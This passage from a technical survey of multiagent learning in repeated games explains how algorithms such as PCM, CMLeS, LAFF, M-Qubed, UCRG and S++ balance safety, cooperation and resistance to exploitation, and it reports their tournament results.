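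Learning takes much longer with the larger class. With two actions each, there are 4 possible histories of one round, 1,024 of five rounds and about a million of ten. A partner might reward the learner after only one of these histories, so the learner has to sample them all. Some histories may also be hard to reach. Powers and Shoham describe a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma that always defects after the learner defects. After the learner cooperates, the partner cooperates if it also cooperated in the last round, and otherwise returns to cooperation with only a small probability. If that probability is 0.001, the learner would need to cooperate for about 1,000 rounds, earning nothing in nearly all of them, before it could distinguish this partner from one that always defects.

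Powers and Shoham give a training period that depends on |A|ᵏ/λ, where |A|ᵏ is the number of histories and λ is the lowest probability that the partner gives to any action. Powers and colleagues later gave a far larger bound for partners that also respond to their own past actions. It includes a factor of 1/λ raised to the power of the number of histories, which now include both players' actions. With two actions each and λ = 0.1, this factor is 10⁴ for a memory of one round and 10¹⁶ for two. They regard such figures as very pessimistic, but their tests mostly used a memory of one round.

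### Recognising a copy

Powers and colleagues added a signal to meet the stronger requirement of auto-compatibility. Their algorithm PCM ("Partition, Coordinate, and Monitor") plays one action for a fixed number of rounds and then another for the same number. If the partner's behaviour changes in the same way, PCM treats it as a possible copy of itself, because a stationary partner is very unlikely to produce this pattern by chance.

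The two players then look for the cycle of actions with the highest total payoff among those that give each player at least its security level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is mutual cooperation, and in the Security Game it is (b, d), with payoffs of (1.00, 0.67). PCM keeps checking its payoff, and if it gets less than the cycle should provide, it stops treating the partner as a copy and plays maximin. A partner could try to imitate the signal, but it would then have to keep to the cycle to avoid detection.

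This solves the problem of choosing among many equilibria by building the same choice into both programs, but it does not help a learner cooperate with a stranger that has a different signal. A further version for two-player games, TPCM(A), therefore begins with a teaching period in which it uses Godfather. If Godfather works on a partner that is neither a copy nor in the target class, TPCM(A) keeps using it. If not, it plays the best response it has learned, and it still falls back on maximin when its average payoff drops below its security level.

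PCM also extends the criteria to more than two players. However, all these algorithms must be given every player's payoffs in advance and must observe every action.

### The GAMUT tournaments

Powers and Shoham tested their algorithms on GAMUT, a program that generates random examples of many standard types of game. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted towards the score.

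In the first tournament, MetaStrategy faced six learning algorithms, four fixed strategies and itself. It earned more than any other contestant against every opponent except itself. The mixed version of Bully earned more against MetaStrategy than MetaStrategy did, because MetaStrategy always gives way to it in games like Chicken. In self-play, MetaStrategy came a close second to Hyper-Q, a learner that bases its choices on an estimate of the partner's strategy. Hyper-Q sometimes reached outcomes that have high total payoffs but that MetaStrategy doesn't consider. The two versions of Bully finished near the bottom in self-play. MetaStrategy also did worse in some games because, when several actions were equally good for it, it chose the one that was best for its opponent.

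Manipulator did best in nearly every type of game in the second tournament, and it had the highest self-play score of any contestant. It had several weaknesses:

- Godfather beat it in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Hawk and Dove, a relative of Chicken. Godfather does no exploring, so its threat is clearer, and it waits longer for its opponent to give in. The same stubbornness hurt Godfather in games where a player has to adapt to its opponent.
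- In highly competitive games such as Matching Pennies and rock-paper-scissors, Manipulator had no deal to offer, and it did much less well than elsewhere.
- MetaStrategy did slightly better against opponents outside both algorithms' target classes, mainly because Manipulator has to mix its actions while it explores.

A third set of tests covered the PCM family. In two-player self-play, the version for stationary partners averaged 0.496 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.400 for ordinary Q-learning and 0.103 for maximin. Against a range of opponents, TPCM(A) did best in nearly every type of game.

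The scores leave out the first 180,000 rounds, when exploration lowers a learner's payoff. They therefore measure how well an algorithm plays once it has learned, but not whether learning was worth the payoff lost along the way. One test suggests that this loss can be smaller than the theory allows. In four-player games, PCM averaged 0.272 over the last tenth of 200,000 rounds and 0.259 over the last tenth of 5,000. However, that test used the version of PCM for stationary partners, which has much less to learn than Manipulator or TPCM(A).

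### Learning how far back a partner looks

Manipulator and PCM have to explore histories of the maximum length they allow for, even if the partner looks back only one round. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) presents CMLeS ("Convergence with Model Learning and Safety"), an algorithm that avoids much of this exploration by estimating the length of the partner's memory.

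CMLeS needs only an upper limit on the partner's memory. It keeps separate records of how the partner acts after histories of no rounds, one round, two rounds and so on up to just beyond the limit. If the partner remembers K rounds, a record based on K + 1 rounds should make the same predictions as one based on K, apart from chance. A record based on K − 1 rounds should make different predictions. Against tit-for-tat, for example, knowing the last round makes the next action certain, and knowing earlier rounds adds nothing. CMLeS picks the shortest length beyond which the predictions stop changing by more than

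√( (2/v) · ln(4/ρ) ),

where v is the number of times the longer history has occurred and ρ is the chance of error that it accepts. With ρ = 0.01 and 1,000 occurrences, it attributes differences below about 0.11 to chance.

After estimating K, CMLeS treats the last K rounds as the state of a Markov decision process and learns the best action in each state. If no memory length fits the partner's behaviour, it plays maximin. The learning time is polynomial in the number of histories of length K, so it still grows exponentially with the length of the partner's actual memory.

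Chakraborty and Stone tested CMLeS in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma against two partners who defected if CMLeS had defected in any of the last five rounds. They set the upper limit on memory length at ten rounds. This game has 32,768 possible five-round histories and over a billion ten-round histories. CMLeS found the right memory length in about 2,000 rounds and played almost optimally after 16,000. Against partners who acted randomly half the time, it needed about 30,000. PCM was still exploring and did much worse. The comparison put PCM at a disadvantage, because Chakraborty and Stone added a strategy with ten rounds of memory to PCM's target class so that it would have to explore all the longer histories.

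In self-play, CMLeS, like AWESOME, converges to an equilibrium of the stage game that both copies compute in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both copies therefore defect. In the Stag Hunt, they could settle on hunting hare, which would fail even the weak form of compatibility. Chakraborty and Stone say they could easily extend the algorithm to equilibria of the repeated game. The safety guarantee of CMLeS does not cover a partner that knows exactly how it makes its decisions and plans to fool it.

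### Safety and the bully

One objection to the criteria is that a partner from outside the chosen class could exploit the learner. Powers and colleagues reply that the learner still gets its security level, and that a partner who knows how the learner works may find it worthwhile to cooperate. But they admit that the safety criterion causes a problem in Chicken.

If a player always dares, a partner with a safe algorithm must yield in almost every round to get its security level of 1, so the player averages close to 4. Two safe algorithms can't both average 4, so at least one of the players would gain by switching to "always dare". A pair of safe algorithms is therefore never in equilibrium in this game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, safety and equilibrium don't conflict, because a player can punish defection by defecting, which also protects its security level.

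Powers and colleagues keep safety and accept that their algorithms encourage bullying. *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) presents LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly"), an algorithm that gives up safety to deter bullying. LAFF punishes partners who insist on an unfair share, even if this takes its own payoff below its security level.

LAFF has four experts. One learns a best response, one plays Bully, one enforces the egalitarian point and one plays maximin. LAFF tries them in descending order of potential payoff, returning to the best-response expert before trying the next one in the order. It switches experts when its average payoff falls clearly short of the current target. The best-response and maximin experts also test for exploitation. The best-response expert switches to enforcing the egalitarian point if it earns less than a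 fair payoff, and the maximin expert does so if the partner earns more than its egalitarian payoff.

DiGiovanni and Tewari use a version of Chicken in which each player gets 0.5 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. Each player's security level is 0.25, and players who take turns daring average 0.625. Against a partner who always dares, an ordinary learner yields and gets 0.25, while the partner gets 1. LAFF instead dares half the time, as it would if they were taking turns. The partner then averages 0.5, so it would do better to take turns, but LAFF averages 0.125, which is half its security level.

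The main theorem sets a different benchmark for each of three kinds of partner. Against a partner with limited memory, the benchmark is the best-response payoff, provided that it is at least a fair payoff for LAFF. Against a learner that adapts to LAFF, it is the payoff from Bully or from the egalitarian point, depending on what the learner will accept. Against other partners, it is the security level, but only if they earn less than their egalitarian payoff when LAFF plays maximin. With high probability, LAFF's total shortfall grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so its average shortfall vanishes. The theorem also shows that, when the egalitarian point is enforceable, a bully with limited memory can't average more than its egalitarian payoff in the long run.

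DiGiovanni and Tewari ran a tournament of eight algorithms on 11 games, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and 200,000 rounds per match. Bully averaged 0.77 against Manipulator but only 0.61 against LAFF. Deterring Bully lowered LAFF's own payoff, which averaged 0.55 against Bully, compared with 0.65 for Manipulator. When LAFF played itself, it averaged 0.77 in one role and 0.74 in the other. No other algorithm in the tournament earned more against LAFF than LAFF did, so two users who both chose it would have had no reason to switch. But the margins were narrow. M-Qubed, a learner based on Q-learning, came within 0.01 of LAFF's average in one role and 0.02 in the other.

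Bully paired with ordinary Q-learning was also an equilibrium in this tournament, with averages of 0.91 for Bully and 0.63 for Q-learning. Each user would prefer to be the one with Bully, but if both chose it, they would average only 0.48 and 0.44. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that users may find it easier to agree on LAFF, because neither has to accept the worse role.

In three of the games, LAFF kept falling short of its benchmark against some partners, perhaps because 200,000 rounds were too few for its tests to work reliably. It can also punish partners who gain nothing from their stubbornness, which lowers both players' payoffs without deterring anyone. Its standard of fairness is fixed, so it may fail to cooperate with a partner whose standard is different but equally reasonable.

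## Learning when payoffs are unknown: M-Qubed, learning equilibrium and UCRG

MetaStrategy, Manipulator and PCM all start from a table of both players' payoffs. A player needs its own payoffs to compute its security level, and its partner's payoffs to work out an attack strategy or tell whether the partner has anything to gain from cooperating.

Crandall and Goodrich illustrate the second problem with a row player who knows only its own payoffs.

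| | Column player plays c | Column player plays d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row player plays a** | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| **Row player plays b** | 0.0 | 0.7 |

If the column player's payoffs are 1 minus the row player's, the players are pure rivals, and the row player should play a and expect 0.3. If their payoffs are the same, both want (a, d), which gives each 1.0. But if the column player gets 0.4 and 0 in the top row and 1.0 and 0.6 in the bottom row, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The row player then does well to play b for as long as the column player answers with d, even though b is never the best action in a single round.

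Learning only the security level is easier. According to Kuminov and Tennenholtz, in *As Safe As It Gets*, Banos and Megiddo proved that a player who sees only its own payoffs can eventually average its security level in any repeated game, and later work found an efficient method. Exp3 is one such method, but like other no-regret algorithms it ends up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### M-Qubed

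*Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005) introduced M-Qubed for a player that sees both players' actions but only its own payoffs. The 2005 version estimates the player's payoff table during play. The 2011 version, which the rest of this account follows, assumes that the player knows its table from the start.

M-Qubed treats the last joint action as the state of the game, so a game with two actions each has four states. For each state s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the payoffs to come, in which a payoff n rounds ahead counts for only 0.95ⁿ of its value. After a round that pays r and leads to state s′, it updates the estimate:

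Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + 0.95 · V(s′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is a small learning rate, and V(s′) is the average of the estimates in s′, weighted by M-Qubed's probability of choosing each action there. The states let M-Qubed account for the partner's response to an action. Against tit-for-tat, defecting gives a high immediate payoff but leads to a state in which the partner defects, which lowers the estimate for defecting.

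Three tendencies determine how M-Qubed uses these estimates. The first is optimism. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and every estimate starts there. When an action yields less than its estimate, the estimate falls, so M-Qubed moves on to actions it has tried less. In Crandall's Prisoner's Dilemma, lasting mutual cooperation is worth 0.6/0.05 = 12 and lasting mutual defection is worth 4. The falling estimates reach 12 long before they reach 4, and at 12 mutual cooperation can keep the estimate for cooperating steady while the others continue to fall.

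The second tendency is to play a best response. M-Qubed picks the action with the highest estimate if that estimate exceeds the discounted value of earning its security level forever. Otherwise it plays its maximin strategy, which may be mixed. It therefore behaves predictably when coordination seems to offer a gain and randomises in games like Matching Pennies. If it hasn't recently visited any of the states with the highest estimates, it also sometimes moves at random, less often over time.

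The third tendency is caution. Estimates can be badly wrong when the partner is learning too, and a partner could exploit a player who trusts those estimates. M-Qubed therefore tracks how far its total payoff has fallen below what its security level would have given. If this loss reaches a fixed limit C, M-Qubed plays its maximin strategy for the rest of the game.

### Why a limit on cumulative loss is enough

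Let S(t) be the player's total payoff after t rounds. The player can play in any way while S(t) is above t·v₁ − C, but must switch permanently to maximin once it isn't.

If the switch never happens, the average payoff S(t)/t is always above v₁ − C/t. If it happens after round τ, the loss was below C one round earlier. A single round can add at most v₁ to the loss, because no payoff is below 0, so S(τ) is at least τ·v₁ − C − v₁. From then on, the maximin strategy has an expected payoff of at least v₁ in every round, whatever the partner does. In both cases,

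expected average payoff ≥ v₁ − (C + v₁)/t,

and the last term vanishes as t grows. Chance can push the actual total below its expected value, but typically only by an amount that grows with √t, which also vanishes from the average. The partner may know the whole algorithm, provided that it can't predict the player's random choices.

The proof uses nothing about M-Qubed's estimates, so other learners can adopt the rule, including those that choose among experts. (The 2005 version had no such limit. It shifted gradually between a trusting rule and a safe one according to which had been paying better, and its proof relies on a property of random walks that the paper states without proof.)

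The 2011 version also has a formula meant to make the agent gradually more cautious before its loss reaches C. The probability of using the cautious rule is (loss/C)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent at half the limit and 35 per cent at nine-tenths of it. As printed, however, the cautious rule still picks the action with the highest estimate until the loss reaches C, so the formula adds no protection before the final switch. This doesn't affect the security proof, which depends only on that switch.

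Crandall and Goodrich set the loss limit C between 200 and 400 in two-action games. M-Qubed can lose that much while it looks for a better outcome, whereas the safe algorithm of Müller and colleagues keeps the expected loss to about 1. In a rock-paper-scissors test with a larger C, the opponent knew M-Qubed's probabilities in every round. M-Qubed earned almost nothing at first and took about 3,500 rounds to reach its security level. A variant without the loss limit never quite reached it.

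Because the switch is permanent, a run of unlucky exploratory moves can lock M-Qubed into maximin even if its partner is stationary and another strategy would earn a much higher payoff. A higher limit makes this less likely but lets a hostile partner inflict larger losses.

### What M-Qubed learns, and how long it takes

Crandall and Goodrich had M-Qubed play copies of itself in ten games for 300,000 rounds each. Its payoffs came close to those of the Nash bargaining solution in nine games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Security Game. In the Stag Hunt and the Security Game, the four other learners they tested usually settled for safer outcomes that paid less. Removing M-Qubed's optimistic starting estimates hurt its performance in self-play more than any other change.

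The scoring scale makes failures look small. It takes the average payoff minus the security level, adds 1, and divides the result by the same expression for the bargaining solution. Permanent mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which earns only the security level, would therefore still score 1/1.4, or 0.71.

M-Qubed failed in the Offset Game, where at most one player can earn anything in a round and the fair solution is to take turns. It remembered only the last joint action, which made turn-taking hard to learn. A longer memory solved the problem but makes learning slower.

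Learning is slow even with one round of memory. Of the 17 algorithms whose improvement in self-play Crandall and Goodrich plotted, the slowest took tens of thousands of rounds to level off in two-action games and longer in five-action games. M-Qubed was the ninth fastest. These results come with no guarantee, and Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* that the evidence that M-Qubed converges to good outcomes is only experimental.

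The same 17 algorithms also played each other in 12 games. M-Qubed had the highest average overall, 0.616 against 0.600 for the runner-up, but its results varied widely.

| Game | M-Qubed's average | M-Qubed's rank | Highest average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security Game | 0.617 | 1 | 0.617 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.301 | 1 | 0.301 |
| Chicken | 0.763 | 8 | 0.920 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.800 | 10 | 0.941 |
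| Coordination Game | 0.666 | 11 | 0.938 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the winning average of 0.301 is much closer to the 0.2 for mutual defection than to the 0.6 for mutual cooperation. M-Qubed cooperates with its copies, but most of the other learners defected. M-Qubed did worst in games where the best strategy was to insist on one's preferred outcome, and it tends to give way. One such game is Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

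Crandall and Goodrich also ran evolutionary tournaments, in which algorithms that earned more became more common. In random games of conflicting interest, M-Qubed took over the whole population. In random constant-sum games it spread at first, but died out after the easily exploited algorithms had gone, because it kept losing a little to the more careful ones as its total loss built up towards the limit C. This limit rises with the number of actions, and in five-action games it is between 1 and 2 per cent of the 300,000 rounds in a match. That was enough to eliminate M-Qubed, although the average loss per round would vanish in an infinite game.

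### The S-algorithm: cooperation without security

M-Qubed's optimistic search comes from the S-algorithm, a much simpler algorithm that uses no information about the partner's actions or payoffs. The S-algorithm is based on satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for seeking an option that is good enough rather than the best. Rajeeva Karandikar and colleagues proposed a version for a few small games in 1998, and Jeff Stimpson and Goodrich later extended it to larger ones.

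The player has an aspiration level, which starts high. If the last payoff was at least as high as the aspiration, the player repeats its action, and otherwise it picks an action at random. The aspiration then moves a little towards the payoff:

new aspiration = λ · old aspiration + (1 − λ) · payoff,

with λ just below 1.

Suppose two such players are in Powers and Shoham's Prisoner's Dilemma, and both aspirations have dropped to between 1 and 3. If both defect, each gets 1 and is unsatisfied, so both choose at random and have a one in four chance of both cooperating. If they do, both get 3, and neither changes again. If only one defects, it gets 4 and repeats its action, while the other gets 0 and keeps choosing at random until it defects too. The players therefore get many chances to reach mutual cooperation before their aspirations fall to 1, and they get more chances if their aspirations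 move more slowly.

In *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, Crandall and Goodrich (2004) prove that, in a large class of games, the probability that the players settle on a nearly Pareto-optimal cell approaches 1 as λ approaches 1. They compare each cell only with other cells, not with taking turns between cells. In Powers and Shoham's Chicken, for example, two players could stop at (2, 2) although alternating would give each an average of 2.5.

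The theorem excludes some games in which one player has an action with a fixed, fairly high payoff. In the Security Game, for example, action a always gives the row player 0.84, so if the player's aspiration drops below 0.84 and it plays a, it will never try b again.

*Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) uses a zero-sum game to show that a hostile partner can also exploit the S-algorithm. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

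| | Column player plays a | Column player plays b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row player plays A** | 4 | −9 |
| **Row player plays B** | 3 | 2 |

The row player can guarantee 2 by always playing B. In this example, the column player can see the row player's aspiration and next action. The column player first plays a against B for a while, and the payoff of 3 raises the row player's aspiration above 2. The column player then switches to b. The row player, dissatisfied with 2, starts choosing at random and loses 9 when it chooses A. Its aspiration falls until it is satisfied with B again, and the cycle repeats. Crandall and Goodrich call this "pumping". It works because the aspiration reflects recent payoffs more than the long-run average, whereas M-Qubed's loss count weights all past rounds equally.

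Updating aspirations more slowly reduces the damage in this game but not in every game. If the row player also has an action C that pays 1.8 against a, it may play C when its aspiration is below 1.8. The column player can then keep the row player's payoff at 1.8, below its security level of 2, by playing a forever.

Crandall and Goodrich's remedy, SALT, makes occasional learned changes to the aspiration level. They prove that SALT is secure, but only relative to what a player can guarantee with a single action. In Matching Pennies, that guarantee is −1, the worst payoff in the game.

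### Learning algorithms in equilibrium

Under M-Qubed's guarantees, a partner may still gain by switching to a more stubborn algorithm. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) treat the choice of algorithm as a move in a game between the designers, and require the two algorithms to be in equilibrium in every game the players might face, although neither player knows at the start which game it is.

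An efficient learning equilibrium is a pair of algorithms for which, given any small ε and δ, there is a number of rounds T that meets two conditions. If both players follow their algorithms for at least T rounds, each averages within ε of its payoff in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. If one player deviates, its average gain after T more rounds is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. T must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of actions, because otherwise a deviating player might keep gaining for longer than any real game would last.

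Such a pair always exists under perfect monitoring, in which each player sees both actions and both payoffs after every round. Suppose each player has k actions and payoffs lie between 0 and M. The construction has three parts:

1. Player 1 plays each of its actions k times in a row, while player 2 cycles through its own actions. After k² rounds they have visited every cell once, and both know the whole table.
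2. Both compute the same Nash equilibrium of the stage game, using a selection rule built into their algorithms, and play it from then on.
3. If one player departs from this plan, the other switches to punishment for the rest of the game.

A player may deviate in the first few rounds, before the other knows enough to compute an attack strategy. The punisher therefore fills in a table in which its own reward is M minus the deviator's payoff. It enters M in every cell it hasn't seen, as if the deviator would get nothing there. It plays the maximin strategy for this table and corrects each cell when play first reaches it.

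The punishment works quickly because the punisher's table gives the wrong reward only when a new cell comes up. This happens at most k² times, and each error is at most M. Overestimating some rewards can't lower the table's maximin value, so the expected reward according to the table is always at least M − v₂, the amount a fully informed punisher could guarantee. Over n rounds of punishment, the partner's expected total is therefore at most n·v₂ + k²M. The partner gains nothing by avoiding some cells to keep them hidden, because the table is correct in every round in which no new cell appears.

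In Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma, with k = 2 and M = 4, the partner's expected average payoff is within 0.1 of its security level after 160 rounds. Brafman and Tennenholtz also bound the probability of bad luck. Their explicit bound is still polynomial, but it is billions of rounds for the same example.

A player can also use this method to defend itself. If it sees its partner's actions, it can fill in M for each of its own payoffs it doesn't yet know and play a maximin strategy for the resulting table. By the same reasoning, its expected total payoff is at most k²M below n·v₁, even though it starts without knowing any of its payoffs.

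Like other guarantees based on the stage game, this equilibrium still leaves both players defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Punishment makes it unprofitable for a partner to choose a different algorithm, but it doesn't protect a player whose partner has already done so. In Chicken, a player who punishes a partner that always dares gets less than its own security level, as with Littman and Stone's threats.

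### Maximising the total, with side payments

Brafman and Tennenholtz also define a Pareto version, in which the players aim for the cell with the highest total payoff, though that cell may be bad for one of them. *A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each player's security level is 0.3, but the cell with the highest total gives 0.1 to one player and 1.8 to the other, so the first player would do better to play for its security level instead.

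The Pareto version solves this with side payments. The player who gains more from the agreement pays the other in every round, and failing to pay counts as a deviation. Let g₁ and g₂ be the players' gains over their security levels before any payment, with g₁ the larger. The sum g₁ + g₂ can't be negative, because two maximin players already get at least v₁ + v₂ between them, so g₁ is always enough to compensate the other player if g₂ is negative.

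The payment printed in the paper, (g₁ + g₂)/2, isn't always large enough. If g₁ is 1 and g₂ is −0.5, player 1 pays 0.25, which leaves player 2 still 0.25 below its security level and with a reason to deviate. If player 1 instead pays half the difference, (g₁ − g₂)/2, which is 0.75 here, both players end up 0.25 above their security levels. With this correction, the proof that neither player gains by deviating holds.

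In Powers and Shoham's version of Chicken, both formulas give the same answer. One player dares in every round, gets 4 and pays the other 1.5, so each ends up with 2.5, the same as their average from taking turns. The payments require a currency that both players value, in the same units as their payoffs.

### When the partner's payoffs stay hidden

An efficient learning equilibrium may not exist if the players see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this with two games that look the same to player 1. Each cell below lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's payoff in game A, then player 2's payoff in game B.

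| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 6; 0 in A, 9 in B | 0; 100 in A, 1 in B |
| **Bottom** | 5; −100 in A, 11 in B | 1; 500 in A, 10 in B |

In game A, Right is always better for player 2, so the only equilibrium is (Bottom, Right), with payoffs of 1 and 500. In game B, Left is always better for player 2, and the only equilibrium is (Top, Left), with payoffs of 6 and 9. Any pair of algorithms that meets the definition must play (Bottom, Right) nearly all the time in game A and (Top, Left) nearly all the time in game B.

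But player 2 can behave in game B as it would in game A. Player 1 can't tell the difference, so play settles at (Bottom, Right), and player 2 gets 10 instead of 9. Following the algorithm honestly is therefore not a best response for player 2. The deception cuts player 1's payoff from 6 to 1, which is its security level. When payoffs are hidden, player 1 can still guarantee its security level in this game, but not the equilibrium payoff.

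M-Qubed faces the same restriction on what it can observe, so no algorithm of this kind could form an efficient learning equilibrium in every game. Games in which both players always receive the same payoff are an exception, because neither has anything to misrepresent. In these games, even players who can't see each other's actions can choose at random until they have almost certainly tried every pair of actions, and then each can repeat the action it played when it first received its highest payoff.

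### UCRG: payoffs that vary by chance

If a cell's payoffs vary from one visit to the next, visiting every cell once is no longer enough. UCRG ("Upper Confidence for Repeated Games"), the algorithm of Tossou and colleagues, handles payoffs between 0 and 1 drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution for each cell. Both players see both actions and both payoffs. In self-play, the target is the egalitarian point. If several outcomes tie on the smaller of the two gains, the players choose the one with the largest gain for the other player. In the example above, where the highest total left one player with 0.1, this target gives each player about 0.93.

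UCRG keeps an average of each player's payoffs in each cell, with a margin of error of

√( ln(1/δ) / (1.99 · N) ),

where N is the number of visits to the cell and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.15 after 100 visits and 0.05 after 1,000. UCRG takes the top of this range as its estimate of every payoff, which encourages the players to try cells they know little about.

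UCRG estimates payoffs high but security levels low, because a player's gain is its payoff minus its security level. To estimate the security levels, it finds the maximin strategy for the high payoff estimates and then calculates what that strategy would guarantee if all the payoffs were at the bottom of their ranges. When the true payoffs lie within their ranges, this guarantee is never above the true security level, so UCRG never underestimates what the players could gain.

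UCRG then finds the egalitarian point for these estimates, which takes a mix of at most two cells, and has the players visit those cells in the proportions of the mix. It recalculates everything when the number of visits to any cell has doubled. If its error margins for the egalitarian point or the security levels are too wide, it instead has the players visit the cell that contributes most to the uncertainty.

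A tiny error in the estimates can still change the target completely. Suppose player 1 gets 0.5 in every cell, while player 2 gets 1 in one cell and 0.5 in the rest. Player 1 can't gain anything, so the egalitarian target is the cell with payoffs (0.5, 1). Now suppose the true payoff in another cell is 0.5 + ε for both players. Player 1 can gain a little there, and since the egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller gain first, the players should spend nearly all their time in that cell. Player 2's payoff then drops from 1 to slightly more than 0.5.

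UCRG handles such cases by favouring the player with more to gain, as long as the other stays within a small tolerance of its target. This tolerance shrinks as play goes on. Tossou and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each player's total after T rounds falls short of its egalitarian payoff by at most order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall therefore tends to zero, but slowly. In a game with two actions each, their full bound guarantees an average shortfall below 0.1, with 99 per cent confidence, only after about eight million rounds.

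Tossou and colleagues use the same example to prove a lower bound, also of order T^(2/3), so no algorithm can improve much on the rate. To detect a difference of ε, the players need about 1/ε² visits to the second cell. Player 2 loses half a unit on each visit if there is no difference, but if there is one and the players don't look for it, player 1 loses ε in every round. With ε = T^(−1/3), the loss is of order T^(2/3) either way. Over a million rounds, ε would be 0.01, and the players would have to choose between about 10,000 test visits, in which player 2 might lose about 5,000, and the risk that player 1 loses 10,000.

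In simulations of 100,000 rounds, UCRG had a smaller shortfall than a simpler method that explores for a fixed time and then commits to its best estimate. On a version of the hard example, the simpler method's shortfall could grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

These results are for self-play. Against any other partner, Tossou and colleagues have the learner use only the part of UCRG that estimates its maximin strategy. They prove that its total payoff then falls short of T times its security level by at most order √T, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorems assume the learner knows which kind of partner it has. But two copies of UCRG compute the same next move from the same record, so a learner would notice as soon as its partner did something else and could then switch to the safe strategy.

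That response protects the learner but does not deter its partner from deviating. In Chicken, a partner would gain by abandoning UCRG and always daring, as with the safe algorithms of Powers and colleagues.

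## S++: setting aside experts that cannot meet the learner's aspiration

M-Qubed can need thousands of rounds to learn to cooperate, and UCRG's guarantee only becomes useful after millions of rounds. Crandall designed S++ for the many real interactions that last tens or hundreds of rounds. It starts with a small set of ready-made experts, estimates the most each could earn, and ignores any that couldn't earn what the learner currently aims for. The learner must know both players' payoffs, at least roughly, before play begins.

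### Twelve experts for the Prisoner's Dilemma

S++ builds its experts around target solutions, which either repeat one joint action or alternate between two. Crandall leaves out longer patterns because a partner is unlikely to recognise them in a short game. Each target must give both players at least their security levels, and the learner must be able to play so that following the target is the partner's best response. In Crandall's Prisoner's Dilemma, where a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0, six targets qualify.

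| Target solution | Learner's average | Partner's average | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner always cooperates, learner defects every other round | 0.8 | 0.3 | Follower |
| Both always cooperate | 0.6 | 0.6 | Leader, follower |
| Players take turns defecting alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | Leader, follower |
| Mutual cooperation alternates with mutual defection | 0.4 | 0.4 | Leader, follower |
| Learner always cooperates, partner defects every other round | 0.3 | 0.8 | Follower |
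| Both always defect | 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader, follower |

A leader expert plays its part of the target and punishes a partner who gains by deviating from it. There are four leaders, and the two lopsided targets have none because a leader couldn't enforce those targets against a partner that remembers only the last joint action.

A leader punishes until the partner's guilt score, introduced earlier, is back to zero. The score starts at zero and stays there while the partner plays its part. Otherwise, after each round,

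guilt ← max(0, guilt + partner's payoff − partner's target payoff + δ),

where δ is 0.1 if the guilt was zero before the round and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose the target is mutual cooperation and the partner defects. Its guilt becomes 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the leader starts defecting. If the partner keeps defecting too, its guilt falls to 0.1 and then to zero, so the punishment lasts two rounds. The partner has earned 1.4 in three rounds, when cooperating would have earned it 1.8. If it instead goes back to cooperating at once, it gets nothing in the punished round, and one round clears its guilt.

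Each of the six targets also has a follower expert, which plays the learner's part and never punishes. If the last joint action wasn't in the pattern, the follower picks a point in the pattern at random and continues from there. A seventh follower plays maximin. The eighth records how often the partner has chosen each action after each joint action, and computes a best response to that record, discounting later payoffs as M-Qubed does.

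Three of the twelve experts, the maximin expert and both experts for mutual defection, play identically because they defect in every round. The set still covers a useful range of partners, since a leader can teach a partner that learns and a follower can go along with one that insists on its own target. Most of the experts would be dangerous if the learner never switched. The follower for mutual cooperation, for example, gets 0 in every round against a constant defector.

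Larger games produce more experts. In 50 random games with five actions per player, Crandall found between 18 and 187 target solutions.

### Disappointment

Crandall measures how well a learner chooses among its experts by its disappointment, which, like policy regret, takes the partner's reactions into account:

D(T) = max over φ of U(φ, T) − U(T).

U(φ, T) is the learner's expected total payoff after T rounds if it had followed expert φ from the start, and U(T) is its actual total payoff. The experts may have memories or learn during play.

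The first term doesn't depend on what the learner did, so against a given partner, a higher payoff means lower disappointment. This isn't true of another measure, used by de Farias and Megiddo, which compares the learner's average with what each expert earned in the rounds when the learner followed it. If the learner's early behaviour has made its partner uncooperative, every expert may have a poor record, and the learner's average won't fall far below any of them. After 50,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against the S-algorithm, all the expert algorithms that Crandall tested did well on this measure, although their payoffs differed widely.

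Like policy regret, disappointment has the drawback that a learner can't compute it during play. It also depends on the list of experts, so a learner whose only expert is constant defection never has any disappointment, however much cooperation it misses.

With a good list, however, the absence of disappointment would be a very strong property. Crandall's Proposition 2.1 says that such a learner meets all three of Powers and Shoham's criteria if its list has an expert for each. The proof takes one line. Since the best expert's total is at least as high as that of any particular expert φ,

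U(T)/T ≥ U(φ, T)/T − D(T)/T.

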